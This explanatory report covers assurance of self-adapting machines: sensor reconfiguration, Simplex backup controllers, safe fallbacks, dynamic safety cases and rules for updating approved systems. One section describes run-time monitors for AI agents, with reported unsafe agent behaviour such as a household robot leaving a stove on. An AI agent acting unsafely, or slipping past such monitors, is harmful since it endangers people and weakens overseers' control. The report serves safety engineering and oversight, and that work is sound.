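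The vehicle surveys the ocean with up to three sensors that measure the same thing, such as water temperature. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 m, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. It starts at 2.8 m/s with sensors 2 and 3 on and sensor 1 off. Then sensor 3 slows from four measurements a second to one.

In the monitoring step, the software compares the new rate with the stored one and finds a difference large enough to matter. In the analysis step, it puts the new rate into its model, checks which combinations of sensors and speed would still meet the requirements, and picks the best, which here is sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s. In the planning step, it orders the changes: switch sensor 1 on, switch sensor 3 off, then adjust the speed. In the execution step, it sends the commands.

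The order matters because a system has to meet its requirements during an adaptation as well as before and after it, as Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*. If the vehicle switched sensor 3 off first, it would briefly depend on sensor 2 alone.

### Checking the options with a model

ENTRUST's model of each sensor is a Markov chain, which moves between states at random with known rates or probabilities. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates what each configuration would achieve on average. For this vehicle, the expected number of accurate measurements in 10 m is roughly

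N = (10/v) · (r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + r₃p₃)

Here v is the speed, r is the number of measurements a sensor takes per second (zero if it is off), and p is the share of them that are accurate at that speed.

At 2.8 m/s the vehicle covers 10 m in 3.6 seconds. Sensors 2 and 3 normally take about 29 measurements in that time, but only 18 after sensor 3 slows down, so the vehicle would miss its target of 20 even if every measurement were accurate. Sensors 1 and 2 together take nine measurements a second, or 28 over 10 m at 3.2 m/s. Those measurements use about 77 joules, and switching sensors uses a few more, so the new configuration also meets the energy limit.

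The software checks 147 configurations, one for each pairing of 21 speeds with seven sensor combinations. If several meet both requirements, it picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy used and time taken. If none does, or if the check takes more than two seconds, the vehicle sets its speed to zero and waits for a sensor to recover or a person to intervene.

### What ENTRUST chose and how long it took

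Calinescu and colleagues slowed the vehicle's sensors and later restored them during 2,100 seconds of simulated time. The last column of the table shows what they calculated would have happened if the vehicle had kept its original settings.

| Degraded sensors | Sensors chosen | Speed chosen | Accurate measurements per 10 m without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 3.2 m/s | 13 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 3.1 m/s | 15 |
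| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2.1 m/s | 7 |

The software also switched the degraded sensors on briefly from time to time, because it could not otherwise have found out that they had recovered.

The second case study was a currency-trading program that used six online services, including one to watch the market and one to place orders. Each service had two possible providers, which gave 64 configurations. At least 90% of runs had to succeed, and the services could take at most five seconds in total. The failsafe was to skip the order, so that the program never traded on stale data.

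When the success rate of the market-watching service fell from 97.6% to 90%, the software switched to a provider with a rate of 99.5%. This left some reliability to spare, so it also replaced a healthy analysis service with one that was faster but slightly less reliable. One fault changed two parts of the program, so a test that replaced only the faulty service would have covered a combination the software did not use.

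Checking every configuration took less than 1.5 seconds for the underwater vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading program, but adding sensors or providers quickly increases the number of configurations. With the same 21 speeds, a vehicle with six sensors would have 1,323 configurations instead of 147. A trading program with five providers for each service would have 15,625, which would take almost eight minutes to check at 30 milliseconds each. Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. A system with more could end up in its failsafe more often because the check would run out of time. In earlier work, some of the same researchers stored recent results and checked likely future configurations in advance, which often made the choice more than ten times faster.

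Even a two-second loop is too slow to prevent collisions in some machines. At 8 m/s, the delivery vehicle travels 16 m in that time, but it detects obstacles only within 15 m. It could still use such a loop to choose a lower speed after its sensor gets dirty.

The experiments are good evidence that the loop works when its model is right. In 120 further simulations with random values for energy use and priorities, the vehicle found a valid configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped. But the sensors failed in ways the model already allowed for, so the experiments did not test what happens when the model is wrong. The researchers were also testing their own method, on simulated or prototype systems.

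### Run-time verification of AI agents

Researchers have since applied similar methods to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next action. Nobody has a list of an agent's possible behaviours before it runs, so *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns a model of the agent by observing it. It counts how often each action leads from one stage of a task to another, and a model checker repeatedly calculates the agent's chance of success and the expected number of steps.

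Suppose an agent that repairs code succeeds on each attempt with probability s, tries again with probability l, and otherwise gives up. Its chance of eventual success P satisfies P = s + l·P, so

P = s/(1 − l)

and the expected number of attempts is 1/(1 − l). With s = 0.2 and l = 0.7, the agent succeeds 67% of the time after an average of 3.3 attempts. If it later gets stuck more often, so that s = 0.05 and l = 0.93, its success rate rises to 71%, but it now needs 14 attempts. An operator who watched only the success rate would think that the agent had improved.

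AgentGuard can alert a person or stop the agent when such a number crosses a limit. It is a proof of concept, and developers still have to define the stages of the task by hand. Koohestani shows how to connect it to an existing code-repair agent but does not measure how many failures it prevents.

There is more evidence for a related monitor, *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), which estimates the probability that a system will remain safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. Wang and Wei tested it in a driving simulator on seven scenarios, all of which led to a collision or a traffic violation. The table gives the warning time in seconds for four of them.

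| Scenario | Threshold 30% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Second collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Failure to stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Failure to stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The lowest threshold raised no false alarms, but some of its warnings came too late. The delivery vehicle needs 2.3 seconds to react and stop from 8 m/s, so 0.34 seconds' warning would not prevent a collision.

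In Wang and Wei's simulated household tasks, adding a warning to the agent's instructions cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks that it would otherwise have completed. The strictest version, which halted the agent, cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but reduced task completion further. ProbGuard learns its model before deployment and does not update it afterwards, so the probabilities may become wrong as the agent or its surroundings change.

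Treating errors as independent can also make such calculations wrong. Suppose two filters check an agent's messages for personal data, and each misses 1% of it. If the misses are independent, 1 item in 10,000 gets through both. If both filters miss the same unusual formats, as many as 1 in 100 could get through. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the probability of breaking a rule, and this limit holds however the errors are related.

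### A backup controller

A system can keep a simple backup ready instead of searching for a new configuration. In the Simplex architecture, the main controller performs well but may be too complex to verify. Engineers verify a simpler backup controller and a monitor that switches to it before the system gets into danger. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers and update software safely on working machines.

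The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from that state onward. A common rule is to switch when the system could leave the recoverable states before the next check.

The delivery vehicle's backup could be a program that brakes in a straight line. At 8 m/s, the vehicle needs 10.4 m to stop. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the main controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². By the next check, the vehicle could have moved 0.8 m and reached 8.2 m/s, from which it needs 10.9 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup when the obstacle is 11.7 m away.

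This distance depends on how well the brakes work. If wear has reduced the braking from 4 to 3 m/s², a vehicle that switches at 11.7 m will hit the obstacle at about 2.9 m/s, even though the verified backup is unchanged. A designer can allow for wear by assuming weaker brakes, but this leaves the main controller less room to operate.

| Braking the monitor assumes | Distance at which it switches | Room left for the main controller |
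|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 11.7 m | 3.3 m |
| 3.5 m/s² | 12.9 m | 2.1 m |
| 3 m/s² | 14.5 m | 0.5 m |

With the most cautious setting, the vehicle has 0.06 seconds to steer around an obstacle before the backup applies the brakes, so it would stop for many parked cars that it could easily have passed.

Needless interventions can outnumber useful ones. Suppose the main controller would cause a collision in 1 of every 100,000 encounters with an obstacle, and the monitor prevents that collision but also intervenes in 1 of every 1,000 harmless encounters. The vehicle then makes about 100 needless emergency stops for every collision it prevents, and each needless stop could cause a rear-end collision.

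Designers also have to decide when the main controller may take over again. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup keeps control permanently in the traditional design. They add a way to switch back to the main controller and retrain it after its mistake. If the two switching conditions are too similar, a vehicle near the limit may alternate between braking and accelerating. A designer could prevent this by switching to the backup at 11.7 m and returning to the main controller only when the road is clear for at least 15 m.

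Some machines have no backup that engineers can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace this verification. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that systems with this kind of design can always return to the last safe path they calculated. In a case study with simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, the method prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes issued unsafe commands.

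No version helps if the monitor uses the same faulty detector as the main controller. A separate sensor, or at least a different method of detection, reduces this risk. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the backup principle to perception as well as control.

### Working with less

Graceful degradation means giving up some performance or functions to keep the important ones. The delivery vehicle can drive more slowly when its sensor gets dirty. Rearranging the stopping formula gives the highest speed that preserves a margin M:

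v = a · (√(t² + 2(D − M)/a) − t)

For a margin of 4.6 m, with the same invented braking and reaction time as before, the speeds are:

| Detection distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 15 m | 8.0 m/s |
| 12 m | 6.6 m/s |
| 9 m | 4.9 m/s |
| 6 m | 2.4 m/s |
| 4.6 m or less | must stop |

The vehicle can use this table only if it knows how far it can currently detect things, which is hard to determine when a working sensor masks the failure of another. At 2.4 m/s, about the speed of a jogger, the vehicle would also obstruct a road where other traffic moves at 50 km/h.

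After a bad update, a developer can sometimes restore the old software, which is called rollback. This is faster than writing a correction, and engineers have already tested the old version. But rollback removes the update's improvements. If the update repaired a security flaw, rollback reopens it, and an attacker who can trigger a rollback could reopen it on purpose. A vehicle usually has to park first, because it cannot safely restart its driving software in traffic.

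Rolling back to an earlier software version does not help if that version has the same fault. The Waymo cars that drove into floodwater had a weakness in software going back four years, so there was no recent good version to restore. An old version may also no longer work well if the brakes have worn or the street has changed since it was in use.

### When stopping is dangerous

If a system cannot continue safely even in a degraded mode, it should enter a minimal-risk condition, such as being parked or landed. Whether a road vehicle can stop safely depends on where it stops and what is happening around it. Designers often treat stopping as the safe choice, which is usually right on a quiet street.

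Suppose a car stops in a lane and the driver behind reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². The driver needs about 26 m to stop from 25 mph and about 104 m from 65 mph. If the driver is travelling at 65 mph and a bend hides the stopped car until it is 80 m away, the driver will hit it at about 41 mph.

Continuing with a fault may be safer than stopping. In an invented example, a car with a damaged sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision for each minute it drives slowly on the freeway, and a 1 in 1,000 chance for each minute it is stopped in a lane. Driving for two minutes to an exit carries a risk of about 0.02%, while waiting ten minutes in the lane carries a risk of about 1%. If the brakes have failed instead, the risk of driving may be much higher, and stopping at once may be safer.

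A stopped vehicle can also harm people who never come near it, and a designer who counts only collisions would miss this risk. In the San Francisco blackout, stopped robotaxis delayed an ambulance and blocked firefighters.

Stopping also fails as a fallback in other systems, for different reasons. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so the backup controller in Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. An underwater vehicle at zero speed through the water still drifts with the current. A trading program that stops placing orders avoids new mistakes but may leave a customer holding a currency that is losing value.

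Wang and Wei give the example of a household robot that turns on a stove and leaves the kitchen for another task. Halting the robot at that point would leave the stove unattended, so a monitor that can only halt the robot may cause an accident instead of preventing one. The safe response is for the robot to go back, turn off the stove remotely or ask a person for help.

Designers can choose a different fallback for each situation. A car on a freeway could head for the shoulder, and one outside a fire station could clear the entrance before it stops. But each new fallback needs its own tests, and the fault may have disabled parts that the fallback needs. For example, a car that has lost its side sensors may be unable to change lanes safely.

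### Behaviour that nobody tested

The main objection to self-adaptation is that it produces behaviour nobody tested. The underwater vehicle has 147 configurations and 21,462 possible changes between them. Engineers could test every configuration but are unlikely to test every change, let alone every sequence of changes.

Supporters reply that engineers can confine adaptation to verified behaviour. ENTRUST selects configurations only from a fixed list and rejects any that fail the check. Before deployment, Calinescu and colleagues proved that a model of the controller never gets stuck and that it selects zero speed if the analysis takes too long. Engineers can also confine behaviour with a backup controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the authority of a learned controller without having to verify it. The learned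 controller may take any action as long as the conditions for safety hold.

The reply is strong for systems that choose from a list. Not adapting doesn't avoid the problem, because a machine that stays the same when conditions change is also in a situation that nobody tested. With its original settings, the underwater vehicle would have taken as few as 7 accurate measurements where it needed 20.

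However, the check verifies a model, which can be wrong. If algae on a sensor make its readings inaccurate without slowing them down, r stays the same while p falls. Unless the software also measures p, it will approve a configuration that fails. In *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) warn that the system's own adaptations can also make a model outdated. They add that engineers would have to certify the model checker for use during operation.

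Components that keep learning are harder to check because their possible behaviours cannot all be listed. A backup controller can still limit the harm they do if its own assumptions hold. Neither adapting nor falling back covers changes that the designers did not foresee. ENTRUST can replace a slow sensor but cannot design a new one, and a monitor that checks for obstacles will not detect that residents now want five metres of clearance.

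## Keeping the safety case true after deployment

A delivery vehicle may stay safe by slowing down when a sensor is dirty, but the safety case used to approve it still describes a clean sensor. Engineers usually write the safety case before the vehicle enters service, so it rests on predictions about wear, weather and users. For this reason, Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, consider later revision almost inevitable, even if nobody changes the machine or the regulations.

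### What one claim rests on

Suppose the safety case claims that the delivery vehicle stops before it reaches a pedestrian in its path. Three tests support the claim. The detector found pedestrians at 15 m, the computer reacted in 0.3 seconds, and the brakes slowed the vehicle at 4 m/s². The claim applies to speeds up to 8 m/s on an approved set of streets. It also assumes that the vehicle's parts and software stay as they were in the tests.

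| Cause | Change in service | What it undermines | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | worn brake pads | the braking test, done with new pads | the detection and reaction tests |
| Short resources | a second program on the same processor | the reaction test | the braking test |
| New user need | residents want five metres of clearance | the claim, which promises only some clearance | all three tests |
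| Cyber-attack | altered software | every test that involved the software | tests of the brake hardware alone |

The braking test report still accurately records how the brakes performed that day, but it no longer describes the vehicle on the road. The residents' request does not invalidate any of the evidence, but the safety case fails because a margin of 4.6 m cannot support a claim of 5 m.

A cyber-attack can do the most damage to the safety case, because the system may no longer be running the program that was tested. Checking the version number may not reveal this, since an altered program can still report the old number.

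### Tracing the damage

Engineers use impact analysis to work out which evidence still holds after a change and which they must produce again. Kelly and McDermid base their method on Goal Structuring Notation, which draws a safety case as a tree. Large claims branch into smaller ones, and the branches end in evidence. Assumptions and other context appear beside the claims they apply to.

In the first phase, which Kelly and McDermid call the damage phase, engineers mark the item that has come into doubt and follow its links. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads upwards to every claim that relies on it. Doubt about context also spreads downwards, because the smaller claims inherit that context. A flawed braking test therefore casts doubt on the braking claim and the stopping claim above it. A higher speed limit affects everything under the stopping claim, including a detection test that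 engineers ran only at 8 m/s.

In the recovery phase, engineers start from the highest damaged claim and work down. They can weaken the requirement, narrow the context or find new evidence. A repair may damage another part of the argument, so they analyse each repair in the same way.

Kelly and McDermid give the example of a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond in less than five seconds. An analysis of the code puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and separate tests also support the claim that the computer meets its limit. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tests still support the claim with time to spare, so the engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while, but it is better to correct the tool and repeat the analysis. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, they replace the old figure and the main claim still holds.

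The reactor's safety argument still held because it had a safety margin, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone, and two different kinds of evidence. A delivery vehicle's safety argument would have neither protection if it relied on one braking test and had little margin.

The method shows what a change could affect, and an engineer decides what it does affect. It can miss an effect if the tree omits a link. Suppose an update lets the vehicle detect pedestrians at 16 m instead of 15 m but takes 0.2 seconds longer to process each image. Engineers who repeat only the detection test calculate a margin of 5.6 m. The true margin is 4.0 m, less than before the update. If the case doesn't record that reaction time depends on the detector, engineers who follow the links won't know to repeat the reaction test.

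Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that such trees record only some of the dependencies. If a tree omitted an interaction like the one in Waymo's August 2025 release, engineers could miss it, because new prediction software altered the effect of an older feature that nobody had edited. Kelly and McDermid also advise engineers to write down their reasons whenever they decide that a change has no effect, so that others can check them.

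Recording more links means that each change puts more of the argument in doubt. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that impact analysis tends to be too pessimistic and that most maintenance of safety cases is manual, costly and prone to error. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* recommends dividing the case into connected modules to cope with frequent changes.

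### Dynamic safety cases

Impact analysis begins when somebody notices a change. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Ewen Denney, a safety researcher at the agency's Ames Research Center, acknowledged a common perception that with a safety case "you get it approved and then forget about it". He considered the criticism unfair but agreed that a case should be an active document.

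*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) set out a way to do this. In a dynamic safety case, engineers link claims to measurements from operation and decide in advance which results will lead them to revise the argument. Choosing what to measure matters as much here as it does for detecting drift.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes rules for revising an assurance case during a mission. Software checks conditions attached to the evidence, such as whether a sensor signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. It colours the evidence green for high confidence, orange for uncertainty and red for little or no confidence. A claim is green only if all the claims beneath it are green. Under a strict rule, one red claim turns the claim above it red. Under a permissive rule, this happens only if none of the claims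 beneath that higher claim is green.

Only the strict rule makes sense for the delivery vehicle's stopping claim, because a good detector cannot make up for failed brakes. The permissive rule would suit the claim about the reactor's response time, because either the analysis or the tests could support that claim alone.

Between missions, engineers revise the probabilities in the safety case. Suppose the case assumes that the detector fails on 1 trip in 1,000, based on 10 failures in 10,000 trips. At that rate, engineers expect five failures in the next 5,000 trips, and they keep the estimate if there are five or fewer. If there are nine, they raise the estimate to 19 in 15,000, or about 1 in 790, and recalculate the risk of an accident.

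They then compare that risk with the target level of safety, the highest acceptable probability of the accident. If the risk has risen but remains below the target, they can improve a safeguard or accept the increase. If it exceeds the target, operation stops.

Even if the true rate stays at exactly 1 in 1,000, about 38% of 5,000-trip periods will have six or more failures by chance, and this rule will trigger a needless revision each time.

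Commercial and research tools now automate parts of the process. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes a tool that uses safety performance indicators to evaluate each claim and, through the claims, the whole case. Herd and Heinemann calculate how far counter-evidence from operation should lower confidence in an argument, which is more detailed than marking a claim true or false. In ENTRUST, the method that chose sensors for the underwater vehicle, the assurance case also changes with the system.

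### Rovers on a table

*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* describes work by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues on connecting an assurance case to a real machine. They used NASA's Troupe project, which is developing a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. Ground staff already monitor such machines through control software, so the researchers used that software to display measurements relevant to the case.

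A rover estimates its position by filtering noisy sensor readings, and very large errors in the readings can make the filter's estimate inaccurate. The engineers initially estimated that each of two safeguards would catch 99% of these errors. If the safeguards catch fewer, the rover is more likely to hit an obstacle than the safety case assumes. The researchers wrote the safeguards' requirements as exact rules, generated monitors from them and sent the monitors' results to the ground software.

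In the test, one rover stood on a table for a minute before the researchers moved it around and off the table. A monitor counted invalid location changes when the estimated position and speed became implausible. The test is good evidence that the monitors and display worked together, but it provides little evidence for or against the 99% estimate. A safeguard would have to catch 299 large errors in a row before the researchers could be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of such errors.

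The last connection, from the measurements back to the assurance case, was also missing, and Sljivo and colleagues left it for future work. Until someone builds it, a person has to notice a bad measurement on the screen and revise the case.

### A nuclear inspection robot

Abeywickrama and colleagues' 2025 framework is meant to cover the whole life of a system. They call this continuous assurance and divide it into design, operation and later changes. Their example is an imagined robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. It slows down when radiation passes one threshold, and stops and waits for retrieval when radiation passes a higher one.

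| Part of the framework | Status |
|---|---|
| Mathematical checks of models of the robot, for example that its safety controller cannot get stuck | done |
| Software that reruns the probability calculations and rewrites the argument when engineers save a changed list of properties | built |
| Links between the other mathematical checks and the argument | made by hand |
| Monitors that reopen a claim when an assumption fails or confidence drops too low | proposed |
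| Sorting claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after an update, then planning new evidence by cost and importance for safety | proposed |

The finished software removes a source of error, because engineers no longer have to copy results into the argument by hand. But it keeps the argument consistent with a model of the robot, which may differ from the robot itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the robot a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each of a patrol's four moves. The calculated chance of completing the patrol without entering a forbidden zone is then 96%. If worn wheels raise the true chance per move to 3%, the true figure for the patrol falls to 89%, but the software will keep putting 96% in the argument until somebody corrects the model.

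The proposed monitors could reveal this difference, but they are harder to build than the rest of the framework because they need measurements from a working robot. The completed part therefore provides evidence mainly about design, even though the problem it addresses arises in service.

### Robots that work beside people

*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to collaborative robots (cobots), which share a workspace with people. It uses the standards for these robots to decide what the safety case should contain and which indicators to take from it. It also examines how well engineers can monitor, assess and update the case for features such as force limits, speed limits and hand-guiding, in which a person moves the arm by hand.

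Cobots are a sensible place to start because some of the safety claims about them are easy to check by measurement. An operator can compare the force of every recorded contact with the limit, whereas there is no comparable record of the pedestrians a vehicle fails to detect.

Buysse and colleagues also propose a digital twin, a simulation of the actual robot, to cover more situations and reduce uncertainty. Engineers could use it to test thousands of collisions without hurting anyone. However, the twin has to be updated as the robot wears. If the real arm's joints are worn and the simulated ones are still new, the twin will produce more evidence for a claim that is no longer true.

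### When people are part of the argument

Many safety cases assume that people will respond to a machine in a certain way. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on. The buzzer still works, but if the safety case assumes that drivers pay attention to it, that assumption no longer holds.

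*An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) describes a process for checking such assumptions repeatedly. Assessors use two diagrams, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine how well a design helps people anticipate and control the machine in various scenarios. They record the conditions under which each claim about people holds. They repeat the process at set times to update the evidence, and use it between those times to look for signs that the case needs revision.

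The care-home robot's safety case, for example, may still be based on the nurse catching 90% of wrong medicine boxes when she now catches only half. An assessment could find reasons for the decline, such as a display that doesn't show her when the robot is unsure.

The care home would need another method to measure the decline itself, such as putting 20 deliberate errors into supervised checks and counting how many she catches. She would catch about 18 at the old rate and 10 at the new one, a difference too large to explain by chance. If she knows about the test, she may check more carefully, which could make the result too favourable.

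### A baseline that no longer fits

A measurement outside its limit can mean that the system has changed or that its surroundings have. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, distinguishes the two by their effect on the certified baseline, the range of behaviour and conditions that a system's certification covers. A system that leaves its baseline needs restriction, re-evaluation or suspension. If the surroundings no longer match the conditions of certification, the baseline is no longer a valid standard, and the system needs recertification or a revised operational design domain.

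Denney and Pai similarly distinguish environment drift, which happens outside the system, from what they call practical drift, the gradual loosening of safeguards inside the system to improve performance. A period without accidents can make this loosening look harmless.

If worn pads weaken the delivery vehicle's braking, a mechanic can return the vehicle to its baseline. If the city repaves the streets with smoother stone, engineers have to test the braking on the new surface or lower the permitted speed.

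The distinction helps an operator choose the right lasting repair, but it is a poor guide to what to do first. In both cases the vehicle already needs a longer distance to stop, and recertification could take months. A temporary restriction, like the one Waymo imposed on the day of its flood incident, can reduce the risk in the meantime.

### Scarce applications

Buysse and colleagues write that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce". Denney and Pai's tool is still a preliminary version, and neither the rover test nor the nuclear scenario measured whether a dynamic case prevents accidents. The evidence for ordinary safety cases has a similar weakness. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that proponents have justified them with theory and plausible, common-sense arguments.

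The volume of incoming evidence is another obstacle. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists it alongside the difficulty of revising arguments automatically and the lack of common standards. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* includes combining evidence and certifying a system over its lifetime among the open research challenges.

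A fixed safety case also becomes wrong, without warning. An operator can improve on that without automating the whole argument. Linking the stopping claim to brake pressure, reaction time and software version would reveal several of the changes in the first table. This is a convincing reason to start small, but it doesn't show that a large safety case can safely revise itself.

### Thresholds that move with the evidence

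A more serious worry is that updating a safety case automatically may hide bad results. The counting rule from the 2023 work could do this if an operator applied it without other limits. After nine detector failures in 5,000 trips, the expected number of failures for the next 5,000 rises from 5 to 6.3. If nine failures occur in every later period, the expected number keeps rising towards nine. Eventually nine failures no longer trigger a revision, even though the vehicle has not improved and nobody has decided that nine is acceptable.

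Denney and Pai's framework includes protections against practical drift. The target level of safety stays fixed when the estimates change. If an operator relaxes a safeguard, engineers must still count failures by the original standard. They also compare the current risk with the approved risk over time, so a steady rise can reveal drift before the risk reaches the target.

In the runway example, checking only the broad risk category would have missed the first increase in risk. These protections work only if the people who want faster operation cannot also change the target or the definition of a failure.

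According to Denney and colleagues, the traditional view is that a safety argument which needs an update after operation was invalid to begin with. That is too strict when residents ask for more clearance, but it is useful when a prediction turns out to be wrong. If brake pads wear out twice as fast as predicted, engineers should correct that number and also doubt the wear predictions they made for other parts by the same method.

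### What people still have to judge

Software can follow the links in an argument but cannot check whether the argument leaves out something important. If nobody wrote a claim about pedestrians who cross from the left, every claim in the safety case can be marked as supported while the vehicle fails to brake for them. Kelly and McDermid therefore say that a tool cannot assess the effect of a change mechanically. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, add that some uncertainty will always remain because the systems and their surroundings are complex. They recommend repeated reviews that make clear how strong each claim is.

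Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest that automation handle claims with little effect on safety and that people review the important ones. This saves effort, but somebody has to decide which claims are important, and a change in service can make that decision outdated too. A claim about the delivery vehicle's parcel weight may look minor until heavier parcels lengthen the vehicle's stopping distance.

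If too many claims reopen by mistake, reviewers may also develop alarm fatigue and start approving reopened claims out of habit.

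## Rules for systems that change after approval

Engineers can revise a safety case themselves, but they may need a regulator's permission for the system change that made the revision necessary. The rules depend on the product and the country, and as of December 2026, several of the most relevant ones have not taken effect.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on change control plans | medical devices that use AI | in use; current version from August 2025 |
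| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | cybersecurity and software updates of road vehicles | in force since January 2021 in countries that apply them |
| UN Regulation 185 | automated driving | not in force before 30 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI in sensitive uses and in regulated products | start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | machines, including many robots | applies from 20 January 2027 |
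| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | self-driving vehicles in Great Britain | passed; in 2025 the government planned full operation for late 2027 |
| US recall law | safety defects in road vehicles | in force |

### Which changes need fresh approval

A company that retrains its software every few months would constantly be applying for approval if each new version needed its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a company get a list of future changes approved together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what the plan for these changes should contain.

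Suppose a company sells software that warns hospital staff of dangerous heart rhythms. It catches 95% of them but raises too many false alarms. The company's plan would have three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes. The company will retrain the software on new recordings to reduce false alarms.
2. A protocol for making and testing them. Each new version must catch at least 95% of 1,000 dangerous episodes that played no part in its training, and raise fewer false alarms than the old one.
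3. An assessment of their impact. Fewer false alarms would help staff respond to real ones, but a missed rhythm could kill a patient.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. After that, the company does not have to apply again to install a version that passes the protocol. A version that catches 94% of the episodes fails, even if it halves the false alarms. The company must apply again to use the software on children, which the plan does not mention. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

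The protocol needs strict testing rules. A version that really catches 94% of dangerous rhythms has about a 10% chance of reaching 950 out of 1,000 by luck. If the company tries ten such versions, each on new recordings, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts or sets the pass mark above 95%.

The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. Anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies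 a high-risk system, such as a customer who retrains it, takes on the provider's duties.

For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, providers assess their own systems, so a fresh assessment does not always involve an outsider. The definition of a modification also requires somebody to change the system. If a detector gets worse because the streets have changed, no modification has taken place, and only monitoring can reveal the problem.

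The EU Machinery Regulation is stricter about some learning components. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example would be a person detector that stops a warehouse robot and keeps learning while in use. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine's behaviour may develop after sale, and the machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. The wording clearly covers a detector that learns in service, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose training ended at the factory.

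### Software updates on the road

Road vehicles in the EU, Japan and many other countries need type approval, in which an authority checks a design before the manufacturer sells vehicles built to it. UN Regulation 156 (R156) extends this to software. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, says its objective is to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with the type approval.

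The authority first checks the manufacturer's system for managing updates and certifies it for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer then identifies the vehicles that will receive it, checks that it is compatible with them, and looks for effects on other systems. The manufacturer must also decide whether the update affects anything covered by a type approval. If it does, the manufacturer asks the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. If it does not, the manufacturer records its reasons and installs the update.

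Inspectors can identify a vehicle's approved software from a number called the RXSWIN. UL's *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156* gives steering software as an example. The manufacturer defines the number and, as itemis' *UNECE R156* explains, must be able to show at any time which software versions it stands for. R156 also covers updates installed in a workshop. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

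R156 therefore leaves the first decision to the manufacturer. An authority may learn that the decision was wrong only when it audits the records or when vehicles start to behave incorrectly. Checking for effects on other systems is meant to catch interactions like the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall, but engineers still have to recognise them.

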